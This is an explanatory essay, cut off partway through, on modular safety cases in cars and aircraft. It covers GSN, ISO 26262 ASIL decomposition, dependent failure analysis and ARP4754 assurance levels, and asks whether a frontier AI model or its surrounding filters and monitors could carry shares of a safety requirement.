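# Modular safety cases from cars and aircraft, and whether a decomposable frontier AI model could support one

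## What are a safety case, an integrity level and a decomposable model?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies that build nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and cars write safety cases to support major decisions, such as whether to put a system into service. Large systems have many parts and many suppliers, so engineers assign each part some of the safety requirements and divide the argument into pieces that each cover some of the parts. Developers of the most capable AI systems have also become interested in safety cases, but it is not obvious that their systems have parts that could be assigned safety requirements in this way.

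The usual definition of a safety case comes from a British military standard, Defence Standard 00-56. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace the practice to the UK nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. In each industry, regulators moved from prescribing designs to setting safety goals, and left the operator to argue that it had met them. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, take the defining feature of a safety case to be that it is an argument about an outcome. A developer who shows only that it followed the approved procedure has not made a safety case, because it must also explain why following the procedure makes the system safe enough.

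There is little evidence that safety cases work. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, without conclusive proof of their value, and that preparing them can become mere paperwork. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan drew attention to that danger. Even so, practitioners mostly think well of safety cases.

### Hazards and the drawing of an argument

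ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. A steering motor that can turn a car's wheels without being commanded to is a hazard even if it has never caused a crash. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, the chance that the hazardous event happens, and whether anyone can then avoid or limit the harm. A system can therefore be called "acceptably safe" while still containing hazards, provided that the remaining risk is at a level society currently accepts.

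Long arguments are hard to check in prose, so many engineers draw them in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineers' association, publishes its current definition, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Five elements are enough to draw, for example, a manufacturer's argument that its electric power steering is acceptably safe.

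| GSN element | What it holds | In the steering example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The steering system is acceptably safe |
| Strategy | The reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it | Argue over each identified hazard in turn |
| Context | Information that fixes the scope of a claim or strategy | The list of identified hazards |
| Assumption | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | The list contains every credible hazard |
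| Solution | A reference to a piece of evidence | The fault analysis for unintended steering |

The strategy splits the top goal into smaller goals, one for each hazard. For example, one goal is that the risk from unintended steering is acceptably low, and another is that the risk from a sudden loss of power assistance is. Each branch continues downward until it reaches evidence. Arrows run from each goal to whatever supports it, and they must not form a loop, so no claim can support itself.

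An author who draws two goals beneath a third is asserting that the third is true if both of the others are. SCSC warns that using the notation does not establish that the argument is true. The benefit is that a reader can see where to attack it. In the steering example, a reader would attack the assumption, because if the engineers overlooked a hazard, the top claim can be false even when every claim below it is true. An assumption attached to a strategy also applies to the whole argument below it without being restated, which becomes awkward once different companies write different modules.

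### How a hazard gets its integrity level

GSN doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. For electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers take that from ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). The 2018 text is the second edition, and the vocabulary for a new edition was at the working-draft stage in March 2026. The standard's four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent), determine the requirements and safety measures that a developer must apply. A lower classification, QM (quality management), is not an ASIL and requires only ordinary quality processes.

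To find the level, engineers consider a hazard in a particular driving situation and rate it on three scales.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
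| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

A hazard rated zero on any scale falls outside the scheme. For the rest, the standard has a grid of 36 combinations, which gives the same result as adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. A hazard therefore reaches ASIL D only if it has the worst rating on every scale.

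Unintended steering is an ASIL D hazard. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Electric Power Steering System* (Becker, Nasser and colleagues, 2018), written for the US road-safety agency, considers a car travelling at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic, on a good road in good visibility. The steering moves the car sideways when it should not, and the car hits a barrier or another vehicle. Severity is S3 because the chance of injuries in the two worst grades of a standard injury scale exceeds 10 per cent. Exposure is E4 because drivers spend more than a tenth of their time in such conditions. Controllability is C3 because a driver at that speed can do very little. The ratings add up to 10 (3 + 4 + 3), which gives ASIL D. The steering manufacturer JTEKT gives power steering the same three ratings.

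Becker and colleagues drew up 26 driving situations and kept the worst result for each hazard. They rated steering that responds too weakly ASIL C, because the driver still has some control (controllability C2). They rated loss of power assistance ASIL B, assuming the mechanical steering still works. So a single judgement about what a driver can manage moves a hazard by a whole level. *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?*, a guide from the engineering software supplier Jama Software, identifies controllability as the rating teams argue about most.

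Engineers assign the level to a safety goal, the top-level requirement that addresses a hazard. Here the goal is to prevent unintended self-steering in any direction under all operating conditions. Engineers then derive detailed requirements for sensors, motors and software, which inherit the goal's ASIL unless engineers split a requirement under special rules. The four safety goals for the steering system led to 125 such requirements.

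The three scales do not measure how often the steering fails, although that frequency is part of the general definition of risk. An ASIL sets how rigorously the developer must work to keep failures rare, but includes no estimate of how often they occur. ISO's reason for this has to do with the kinds of failure involved.

### Failures that share a cause

A random hardware failure comes from a physical fault, typically due to wear, such as a cracked solder joint or a dead sensor chip. Nobody can predict when one will happen, but the failures follow a probability distribution. Engineers can predict their rates with reasonable accuracy, according to Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a glossary for users of a safety-analysis tool. A systematic failure comes from a mistake. *Systematic failure* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, Electropedia, defines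 it as a failure that occurs consistently under particular conditions and originates in the item's specification, design, manufacture, installation, operation or maintenance.

ISO counts all software faults as systematic because software does not wear out. The steering study includes both kinds of fault. An internal hardware failure can make the torque sensor send a wrong reading, and a programming error can make the control module turn the rear wheels when nobody has steered. The sensor failure affects one car, but the programming error is present in every car with that software and can cause the same malfunction under the same conditions.

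The distinction determines what a second copy is worth. Suppose that a steering controller has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking down through wear on a given trip, and the manufacturer fits two. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance of losing both is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Now suppose that the fault is in the program, and that a certain combination of speed and steering angle triggers it on one trip in 1,000. Both controllers run the same program and both meet the same combination, so the chance of losing both is still one in 1,000. In general

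P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed),

and an engineer may replace the last term with the plain P(B fails) only where the failure of A makes the failure of B no more likely. Ansys defines dependent failures in just these terms, as failures whose joint probability is not the simple product of the separate ones.

According to ISO, an ASIL primarily concerns systematic failures, although ISO 26262 also sets numerical targets for random hardware failures. By contrast, the older industrial standard from which ISO 26262 descends expresses its integrity levels as probabilities. In ASIL decomposition, redundant elements share a safety requirement and each works to a lower ASIL. ISO excludes the requirements on random hardware failure from decomposition, so a manufacturer has to justify the split by showing that the elements will not fail together because of a mistake,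 rather than by multiplying their random failure rates.

Elements can fail together through a common cause or through a cascade. In a common cause failure, a single event or root cause directly makes two or more elements fail. In a cascading failure, the failure of one element makes another fail. For example, one hazard of an airbag is that it inflates when there has been no crash. ISO sketches a design with two accelerometers, mounted along different axes, and two firing circuits, in which the bag inflates only if both circuits close. If an engineer entered the same wrong threshold for both sensors, and a deep pothole then closed both circuits, that would be a common cause failure. If one circuit developed a short and fed current into the other, causing it to close as well, that would be a cascading failure. Electrical insulation between the circuits would stop the cascade but would not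 correct the wrong threshold.

Common causes can also defeat cross-checks. In an example from ISO, a system compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift the same way, the difference stays below 5 °C and the system does not switch to the safe state. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015) notes that such failures make redundancy less effective.

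### Frontier models and two ways to take one apart

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available. It is a neural network, which uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Engineers choose the data and write the training procedure, which adjusts the parameters until the outputs score well. A steering engineer can write down how much torque the motor should supply at each speed, but no one writes an equivalent document for a frontier model, and its developers discover much of what it can do by testing it after training.

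"Failure" is less clearly defined for a frontier model than for a steering motor. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour and explicitly excludes nominal performance. A malfunction is a departure from the design intent, which for a learned behaviour may exist only in outline. A frontier model can therefore produce a dangerous answer while all its hardware and code work as intended. Such an answer resembles a systematic failure more than a random one, because it results from how the developer made the model, every copy has the same parameters, and similar inputs tend to produce it again. However, many systems choose their words partly at random, so the result varies from one run to the next.

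No one uses the model alone, either. Buhl and colleagues illustrate a frontier safety case with an imaginary system in which anyone with a free online account can use a trillion-parameter network, while a second AI watches for misuse and alerts a member of staff. The objective is to keep the probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year, and the argument is that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause one. Buhl and colleagues do not vouch for the example's soundness. Its stated environment is open-ended use by the public, whereas the steering engineers could work from 26 driving situations.

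"Decomposable" can therefore refer to two different things, the first of which is the network itself. A network is decomposable if someone can divide its computation into identified parts whose interactions are few enough to describe. Layers are easy to identify because engineers lay them out before training, but they need not match the functions that the network learns. A part in this sense would be, for example, a set of parameters that holds the model's knowledge of dangerous viruses and that a developer could remove or disable without much effect on the rest of the network.

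The second is the system around the network. Habli and colleagues say AI systems typically combine frontier models, other machine-learning components, conventional software, hardware and human operators. The parts include the model, a filter that screens its answers, the permissions that limit which files or machines it can reach, and the person who approves its actions. A developer can list these parts without knowing what happens inside the network, and can replace the filter without retraining the model.

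An AI system might be required not to give a member of the public workable instructions for a biological weapon. A developer could divide this requirement between the model, which should refuse, and a filter, which should block the answer if the model does not refuse. The developer could also divide it within the network, between a removable store of knowledge and the trained habit of refusing. The question is whether a part of either kind can carry a share of a safety requirement, as the second firing circuit does in an airbag. Engineers would have to be able to state and test the part's duty, and have good reason to believe that it will not fail at the same time as its partner.

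## When does ISO 26262 let two elements share one safety requirement?

ISO 26262 allows two elements to share a safety requirement at lower ASILs if either could meet the whole requirement alone and no plausible single cause would stop both from meeting it. The rules are in Part 9, where clause 5 covers the split, clause 6 covers elements with different ASILs that sit side by side, and clause 7 covers the search for failures that would affect both elements. China adopted the standard with small changes, and Code of China's *Road Vehicles* (2017) translates the Chinese version of the first edition's Part 9 into English.

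### Splitting a requirement

ASIL decomposition is an optional exception to the rule that every requirement inherits the ASIL of its safety goal. Engineers replace one requirement at a time with redundant ones and assign these to separate elements. Clause 5.4.4 reads: "Each decomposed safety requirement shall comply with the initial safety requirement by itself." The airbag with two firing circuits satisfies this condition, because either circuit can prevent unwanted inflation by staying open. Two brakes that each supply half the force needed to stop a car do not, because neither can stop the car alone.

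The two new requirements can have the same wording. In *ASILデコンポジション (2)*, a post on a Japanese functional safety blog, sakurai (2018) starts from a requirement that a control unit must not send a certain "on" signal while the car is moving, and assigns it unchanged to both the microcontroller and a simple circuit that can cut the signal off.

The elements must also be sufficiently independent. If they are not, both keep the original ASIL. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) repeats this rule for self-driving cars. Two copies of the same device or program are usually not independent enough, because a mistake in one is also in the other. Clause 5 makes an exception only if an analysis shows that the copies are sufficiently independent, or that anything that could make both fail would leave the system in a safe state.

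The standard permits these pairs, which No Magic, a supplier of modelling software, also lists in its user manual:

| Original ASIL | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), or B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets is the ASIL of the safety goal, so C(D) means that engineers develop the element to ASIL C but the element serves a goal rated ASIL D. The bracketed letter matters because some duties stay at that original level. Elsewhere in the standard, an ASIL alone in brackets, such as (B), means that the text is a recommendation rather than a requirement at that level.

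Engineers can split a requirement again, for example C(D) into B(D) + A(D). Three elements, at B(D), A(D) and A(D), then share the ASIL D goal. The letter in brackets stays D, and each element must be independent of the other two.

Some copies of the table online contain errors, but a copy is easy to check. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, every permitted pair adds up to the original level. *Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements* (Azevedo, Parker and colleagues) lists the pairs for ASIL D this way, and *A study of automatic allocation of automotive safety requirements in two modes* (Parker, Godof and colleagues, 2018) does the same for ASIL C. A manufacturer may also choose higher levels than the table requires, at extra cost.

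Often one element performs the function and the other only supervises it. Clause 5.4.7 recommends giving the supervising element, or safety mechanism, the higher ASIL, since it is generally smaller and simpler. With D(D) + QM(D), a small circuit must meet the full ASIL D, while ordinary quality processes can be enough for the complicated software it supervises. Sakurai points out that this is attractive to manufacturers because they can reuse their existing microcontroller software.

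### What stays at the original level

After the split, engineers must develop each element to at least its new, lower ASIL at the system, hardware and software levels, according to clause 5.4.11 of the second edition, which the Chinese engineering blog post *ISO26262 Part 9 之 ASIL分解的意义* quotes in English. The split does not change the targets for two hardware evaluations, which assess how well the design covers random faults and how likely such faults are to violate the safety goal.

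A controller marked QM(D) has no ASIL for systematic failures but still has ASIL D targets for random hardware failures, as sakurai explains in answer to a reader. The same exchange cites clause 5.4.12, under which engineers integrate the two elements at the original ASIL. This is sensible, because a mistake in how the elements fit together could disable both even if neither is faulty.

Some parts cannot take a lower ASIL. If two controllers can each drive a motor and a selector decides which one does, the selector generally keeps the original ASIL, because the redundancy does not help if the selector fails.

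For systems that cannot be made safe by switching them off, such as brakes, the first edition also required the manufacturer to show that enough of the redundant elements would remain available. The second edition deleted the sentence containing this requirement, according to the Standardization Administration of China's *Road vehicles* (2022), the later Chinese adoption, which lists the changes clause by clause. In the same revision, ISO added guidance on fault tolerance elsewhere.

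### Independence and freedom from interference

A steering computer might run an ASIL D torque calculation alongside a program that only records faults for the garage. The recorder has no safety duty and does not back up the torque calculation, so decomposition does not apply. But if the recorder writes to the wrong memory, it could corrupt the torque value. Clause 6 covers this situation, which the standard calls coexistence. By default, all the software in an element takes the highest ASIL of any part of it. The manufacturer can keep the recorder at QM only by showing that it cannot cause a failure in the torque calculation that would violate a safety requirement.

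The property needed here is freedom from interference, which means the absence of cascading failures that could violate a safety requirement. Independence is stricter because it also rules out common cause failures. If a faulty power supply stops both the recorder and the torque calculation, it does not violate freedom from interference, because neither program made the other fail. The shared failure would matter a great deal if one program were a backup for the other.

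exida, a functional-safety certification company, draws attention to two details of these definitions. A cascading failure counts only if it leads to a violation of a safety goal, so two elements can be free from interference even though one sometimes makes the other fail harmlessly. In addition, clause 6 uses the word "interference" in a narrower sense, for failures that spread from a part with a lower ASIL, or none, to a part with a higher one. Two ASIL B programs cannot interfere with each other in that sense, but they can still lack freedom from interference as the vocabulary of the standard defines it. exida suggests that "ASIL up level interference" would be a clearer name for the narrower idea.

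ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry's association, compares two ways to deal with coexistence. In a "maximum ASIL" design, manufacturers develop all the software to the highest level present, without technical barriers. This suits a computer whose functions are mostly safety-related. However, even ASIL D software contains errors, and nothing in the design stops them from spreading. Software from another company is also hard to include, because the manufacturer may not know how that company developed it.

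In a "mixed ASIL" design, the manufacturer separates the software and must prevent one program from overwriting another's memory, taking up its processing time, or corrupting or delaying the messages it depends on. The barriers vary in strength. Engineers can place a known pattern between two memory areas and check it periodically, which makes them more likely to detect an overrun. They can also store each safety-related value twice, the second time with every bit inverted, and compare the copies before use. The processor's memory protection unit can prevent the faulty write, and ZVEI considers it typically necessary for ASIL C and D. Engineers must develop every barrier to the highest ASIL on the computer.

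Coexistence lets the fault recorder stay at QM, but it never lowers the ASIL of the torque calculation. To lower that ASIL, a manufacturer needs a second element that could prevent the hazard on its own, and must rule out common-cause failures as well as cascading failures.

### A steering controller and its torque limiter

Suppose a manufacturer wants to split the ASIL D requirement that the power steering must not turn the wheels unless the driver or another vehicle system requests it. The controller calculates how much torque the motor should supply. The manufacturer adds a limiter, which disconnects the motor if the torque doesn't match a request.

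Clause 5.4.4 requires the limiter to be able to prevent unintended steering even if the controller commands the worst torque it can. A fixed upper limit would not achieve that, because Becker and colleagues specify more assistance at low speed than at high speed, and a limit high enough for parking would permit a dangerous torque on a motorway. The limiter therefore needs data on the car's speed and the driver's steering input. The controller uses the same data, which makes independence harder to achieve.

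In *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition*, a talk to automotive engineers in Milan, Favaro and Piovesan (2011) describe a similar design. A processor operates a motor that must not start by mistake. According to the hazard analysis, a mistaken start is dangerous only above a certain speed, so they consider adding a speed check in software on the same processor. Adding the check does not by itself lower any ASIL, and the check would share an operating system, firmware, memory and arithmetic unit with the motor program. They decide this raises too many problems and move the check to a programmable gate array, a chip with logic that engineers set once. It has its own clock and power supply, runs no software, and costs about a tenth as much as a full microprocessor. They assign D(D) to the check and lower the processor's share of the requirement to QM(D).

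The steering manufacturer could choose the same pair, but Clause 5.4.2 requires engineers to decompose each requirement individually, and the steering controller has more than one. Becker and colleagues rate the goal of providing the correct level of assistance ASIL C, and a limiter that can only disconnect the motor cannot help a driver who gets too little assistance. The controller therefore still needs ASIL C development for that goal, so the split lowers its level only from D to C, not to QM. The limiter could also disconnect the motor unnecessarily, and the sudden loss of assistance would be an ASIL B hazard.

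The manufacturer must then carry out a dependent failure analysis under clause 7. Engineers identify the elements that need to be independent and look for anything that links them. For each link, they ask whether a foreseeable event could act through it and violate the requirement. If so, they remove the link or add a measure that prevents the failure or makes it safe. Clause 7.4.4 lists kinds of cause to consider, including environmental conditions and mistakes in development, manufacture, installation and servicing. According to the Standardization Administration of China's list of changes, the second edition added ageing and wear, along with requirements on how detailed and rigorous the analysis must be and how to verify it.

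For the controller and the limiter, the analysis might begin like this:

| Link | How it could defeat both elements | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | A voltage surge destroys the limiter while the controller goes on driving the motor the wrong way | Separate voltage regulators, and a switch that opens when the limiter dies |
| Clock | A slow clock makes the controller hold a torque too long, and makes the limiter measure the time as normal | Separate clocks, each checked against the other |
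| Sensor | The torque sensor reports a push on the steering wheel that never happened, so both elements treat the motor's torque as wanted | A second sensor for the limiter, preferably of a different type |
| Compiler | A bug in the compiler, the tool that translates program code for the chip, puts the same arithmetic error into both elements | A limiter in fixed logic, or a different compiler |
| Specification | The list of permitted torques contains a wrong figure, and both teams implement it faithfully | Separate calculation of the limiter's figures, and tests in a car |
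| Staff | One engineer misunderstands the requirement and designs both elements accordingly | Different designers and reviewers |

Whether the shared power supply is a problem depends on how it fails. If it goes dead, both elements stop, the motor stops, and the driver steers by hand. One cause has stopped both elements, but the car has not steered itself, so this failure does not count against independence for the ASIL D requirement. It does violate the ASIL B goal of not losing assistance unexpectedly, and Becker and colleagues require a redundant low-voltage supply. A surge is more serious because it could disable the limiter and leave the controller running.

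Information is harder to separate than electricity. In the system that Becker and colleagues studied, the speed signal may come from the brake system over a data bus that many devices use, and an overloaded bus can keep an updated speed from reaching the controller. If the limiter reads the same message, both elements could go on using a parking speed after the car has joined a motorway. The manufacturer could give the limiter its own speed sensor, or keep the shared source and develop it to ASIL D, because a part that can violate the safety goal by failing alone keeps the full ASIL. With a shared source, the split would cover only what happens after the signal arrives.

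None of the hardware measures in the table protects against a mistake in the specification. Separate chips, clocks and sensors don't correct a wrong torque figure in a document both teams use. Employing different people helps, but they may share training and assumptions, and experiments have found that separate teams sometimes make the same mistakes. Engineers can't list a misunderstanding that everybody on the project shares, so this part of the analysis depends most on the analysts' judgement.

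Many of the dangers come from outside the steering system. Becker and colleagues identified 798 distinct causes that could lead to an unsafe action by the system or its driver, and 58 per cent of them are external disturbances (250) or harmful interactions with components in the rest of the vehicle (216). Not all of these would affect both the controller and the limiter, but if the manufacturer puts the two in one housing, water, heat or electrical noise that reaches one can probably reach the other.

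If the manufacturer cannot deal with a link in one of these ways, both elements go back to ASIL D.

### How engineers misuse decomposition

Ward and Crozier (2012), in *The uses and abuses of ASIL decomposition in ISO 26262*, consider the term "ASIL decomposition" misleading and "requirements decomposition" more accurate. Engineers who believe they are decomposing an ASIL, or an element, tend not to ask whether each new requirement satisfies the original one by itself.

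One example concerns a car that steers with all four wheels. The original requirement, at ASIL D, is that a failure in moving the wheels must not leave the vehicle without directional control. An engineer wrongly splits it into a C(D) requirement that the front wheels provide directional control and an A(D) requirement that the rear wheels do. The standard's table permits pairing C with A, so the split passes that check. However, if the front wheels jam at full left lock, the rear wheels can't keep the car on the road. Sakurai (2020) explains that the engineer has divided the machinery rather than the requirement. The two sets of wheels also take their commands from one control unit, so they would not be independent even if either could steer the car alone.

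Another misuse is to start from the lower ASIL that engineers want. Ward and Crozier report that engineers with an ASIL D goal frequently ask how to make it out of ASIL B elements, as though these were building blocks. *「ASIL」分解の誤解* ("Misunderstandings of 'ASIL' decomposition"; sakurai, 2020) quotes the passage and adds that the same question is typical in Japan. A lower ASIL can result from a sound redundant design, but choosing one does not create the redundancy.

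D'Ambrosio and Debouk, who helped write the standard, found that companies did not always apply decomposition as intended (*ASIL Decomposition*, 2013). They suggest two possible commercial reasons. A car maker has to divide a system among suppliers and give each of them a requirement, and designers often start from components that already have an ASIL attached. But "ASIL B component" is a loose expression. Favaro and Piovesan point out that engineers can design a hardware element to satisfy requirements up to a certain ASIL in a given system, but not in every possible system. Two such components may have been developed on assumptions that do not hold in the new car, or may contain the same chip.

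The arithmetic is useful for checking the table, but it encourages this way of thinking. B + B = D correctly describes a permitted pair, but the numbers are only ranks. They do not measure how much safer one level is than another, and nothing in the sum represents independence. Before the first edition of ISO 26262 appeared, Ward, Jesty and Rivett (2009) had already complained in *Decomposition Scheme in Automotive Hazard Analysis* that standards presented schemes of this kind without any justification.

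Azevedo and colleagues extended a program called HiP-HOPS to work out which combinations of failures cause each hazard and then share the hazard's ASIL among the failures in each combination. For the brakes on a single wheel, with two hazards, it found 125 possible allocations. In a later model with four wheels and six hazards, Parker and colleagues counted 11,573 minimal combinations of failures, too many for an engineer to work through by hand. Many failures appear in several combinations, so a choice made for one hazard restricts the choices for others.

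Parker and colleagues go further and treat a combination of two or more failures as showing the independence that decomposition requires. That doesn't follow, because the failures could share a cause. In their example, one combination that would disable the car's rear brakes is the failure of two batteries, but this doesn't rule out a flood or a wiring mistake disabling both at once. The analysis includes such a cause only if somebody has put it into the model. Azevedo and colleagues are more careful, and list the difficulty of proving independence among the issues designers must still consider for themselves.

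The savings are equally uncertain. Azevedo and colleagues use a rough cost scale on which QM costs 0, A costs 10, B costs 20, C costs 40 and D costs 50. Two ASIL B elements then cost 40, compared with 50 for a single ASIL D element. The other two pairs for ASIL D also cost 50, so they save nothing. In their braking example, the cheapest allocation includes a B + B pair. But Favaro and Piovesan reject B + B for their motor as prohibitively expensive, because it would need two full processors and two different sets of software. The scale leaves out the cost of making the elements different, which a manufacturer has to pay to get independence.

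### Why two failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Some engineers apply the idea to random hardware failures and multiply the failure rates of the two elements. This is contrary to the intent that D'Ambrosio and Debouk describe. Sakurai shows that the units also make the calculation wrong. A failure rate is a number of failures per hour, so multiplying two of them gives a number per hour squared, which isn't a rate.

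The mistake is to confuse a rate with a probability. If an element fails at a small constant rate λ, the probability that it fails within T hours is about λT, which has no units. Probabilities can be multiplied if the failures are independent, so the chance that both elements fail within T hours is

λ₁T × λ₂T = λ₁λ₂T².

Dividing by T gives the average rate at which the pair fails over that time, λ₁λ₂T, which is once again a number per hour.

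Suppose that each element fails once per million hours on average and that the car operates for 10,000 hours. Each element has about a 1 in 100 chance of failing in that time, and the chance that both fail is about 1 in 10,000. The average rate for the pair is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁴, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. An engineer who multiplied the two rates to get 10⁻¹² per hour would underestimate the rate by a factor of 10,000, because the calculation omits the operating hours. The average rate also rises the longer the car is in use, since the first failure may go unnoticed for years while the second element works alone. Prompt detection and repair would lower the rate, and a common cause of failure would raise it, possibly by a lot.

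### The next edition

The 2018 text of Part 9 is still current, although ISO has marked it for revision. ISO's *Road vehicles* project entry says work on a new Part 9 began on 21 October 2024, and ISO closed comments on a working draft on 3 March 2026. Part 5, on hardware, and Part 8, on supporting processes, appear to be further ahead. A catalogue of ISO projects lists both as draft international standards, the stage at which national standards bodies vote, with the date 14 October 2026. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the third edition would come out in 2027 and named artificial intelligence as a subject it needed to cover. ISO has addressed AI in road vehicles in a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800.

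## How do aircraft rules divide a function between separate items?

Aircraft rules, like ISO 26262 for cars, let independent items share responsibility for a function at reduced levels of rigour, but they allow smaller reductions. A car maker may pair an ASIL D element with one that has no ASIL, whereas an aircraft manufacturer may lower an item by at most two levels on a five-level scale. Aircraft manufacturers also have less choice about redundancy, because the rules forbid designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe.

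The rules for dividing a function between items are in ARP4754, a recommended practice from the engineering standards body SAE International. According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, SAE released the current revision, ARP4754B, on 20 December 2023 and kept the core principles of the previous one.

### From failure conditions to assurance levels

Engineers start from what the aircraft has to do. For example, controlling the aircraft on the ground includes slowing it down, so losing the ability to slow down is a failure condition (an SAE example used in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis*). Engineers classify each failure condition by the severity of its effects. The classes and permitted probabilities below come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, on how manufacturers of large aeroplanes can comply with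 its rules. ARP4754 links each class to a development assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously engineers must develop the function.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
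| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly some injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The letters run in the opposite direction from those for cars: DAL A is the most demanding level, and ASIL A the least.

The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives it from an objective of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million flight hours. If a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each condition can occur at a hundredth of that rate, or once per billion hours. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, a given condition would then occur about once every 330 years.

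Manufacturers must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. The FAA makes an exception for failures that any experienced person would agree simply will not happen, but manufacturers cannot use probabilities to argue for it. The FAA also counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If one event could disable two hydraulic systems, for example, the loss of both counts as a single failure.

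The arithmetic shows why the regulator insists on this. Suppose a function has two paths, both working at take-off, and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of failing in an hour of flight. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit. But a shared cause that disables both paths once in 100 million hours would by itself bring the failure rate to ten times the limit.

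Hidden failures also weaken the calculation, since a path may have failed long before take-off. The FAA tells manufacturers to eliminate them where practical. For the rest, it accepts designs in which the failure rate multiplied by the time the failure can stay hidden is at most 1 in 1,000. An item that fails once per 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 hours.

### Why software has a level and no failure rate

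The probability limits cover failures, but the FAA classes a mistake in a program as an error, which may cause what ISO calls a systematic failure. The regulators of Brazil, Europe, the United States and Canada point out in the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft* that probably nobody anticipated the conditions that trigger such an error, or the tests would have covered them. Engineers therefore have no sound basis for estimating how often those conditions will arise.

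Testing can't supply the number either. A single test rig would need about 114,000 years to run for a billion hours, and even a run that long without a failure would be weak evidence. Engineers can test a simple device exhaustively, but the FAA accepts that this may be impossible for complex or highly integrated systems, because nobody can list all their possible states.

The alternative is development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to give adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The work must be more rigorous when the possible effects are more severe. DO-178C sets out what each level of rigor requires for software, and DO-254 does the same for electronic hardware. Engineers may include development errors in a diagram of what could cause a catastrophe, but the Certification Management Team does not allow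 them to assign probabilities to those errors. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ therefore does not account for software errors.

### Two items and one catastrophic failure condition

To share a level among several items, engineers first find the functional failure sets. Each is a smallest combination of failures that is enough to cause the failure condition. The allocation rules appear in Sorokos, Papadopoulos and colleagues, in *Automating Allocation of Development Assurance Levels*, which describes the 2010 revision of ARP4754. For a catastrophic failure condition and a set with two independent members, the manufacturer can choose between

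- one member at level A and the other at level C or higher, and
- both members at level B or higher.

Any further members must be at level C or higher. If the set has only one member, that member must be at level A.

If A counts as 4, B as 3, C as 2, D as 1 and E as 0, both options (A with C, or B with B) add up to 6. The permitted pairs for an ASIL D requirement add up to 4 on the equivalent scale. The comparison shows how much less credit the aviation rules give for redundancy, although an ASIL is not equivalent to a DAL. In one example, Sorokos and colleagues assume costs of 50 for level A, 40 for B and 20 for C. The first option then costs 70 and the second 80, compared with 100 for two items at level A.

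The lower levels depend on two kinds of independence. Functional independence means that the members perform different functions, so a mistake in the requirements for one is unlikely to be in the other. Redrawing the same requirement as a diagram does not achieve this. The Certification Management Team recommends a backup that behaves differently, and preferably more simply, or that uses fewer sensors. Item development independence means that the items are developed differently enough that a mistake in designing or building one is unlikely to recur in the other. Two teams that write separate programs from one specification may achieve item development independence but not functional independence.

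Sorokos and colleagues apply the rules to an aircraft's wheel brakes. In normal operation, the Green pump sends hydraulic fluid through a selector valve to a meter valve, which sets the pressure at the brakes. If the pressure drops too low, a control unit switches to the alternate path, which uses the Blue pump and a second meter valve. Losing both pumps would cause a complete loss of braking, so the two pump failures form a functional failure set. The manufacturer could develop both pumps to level B, or one to level A and the other to level C.

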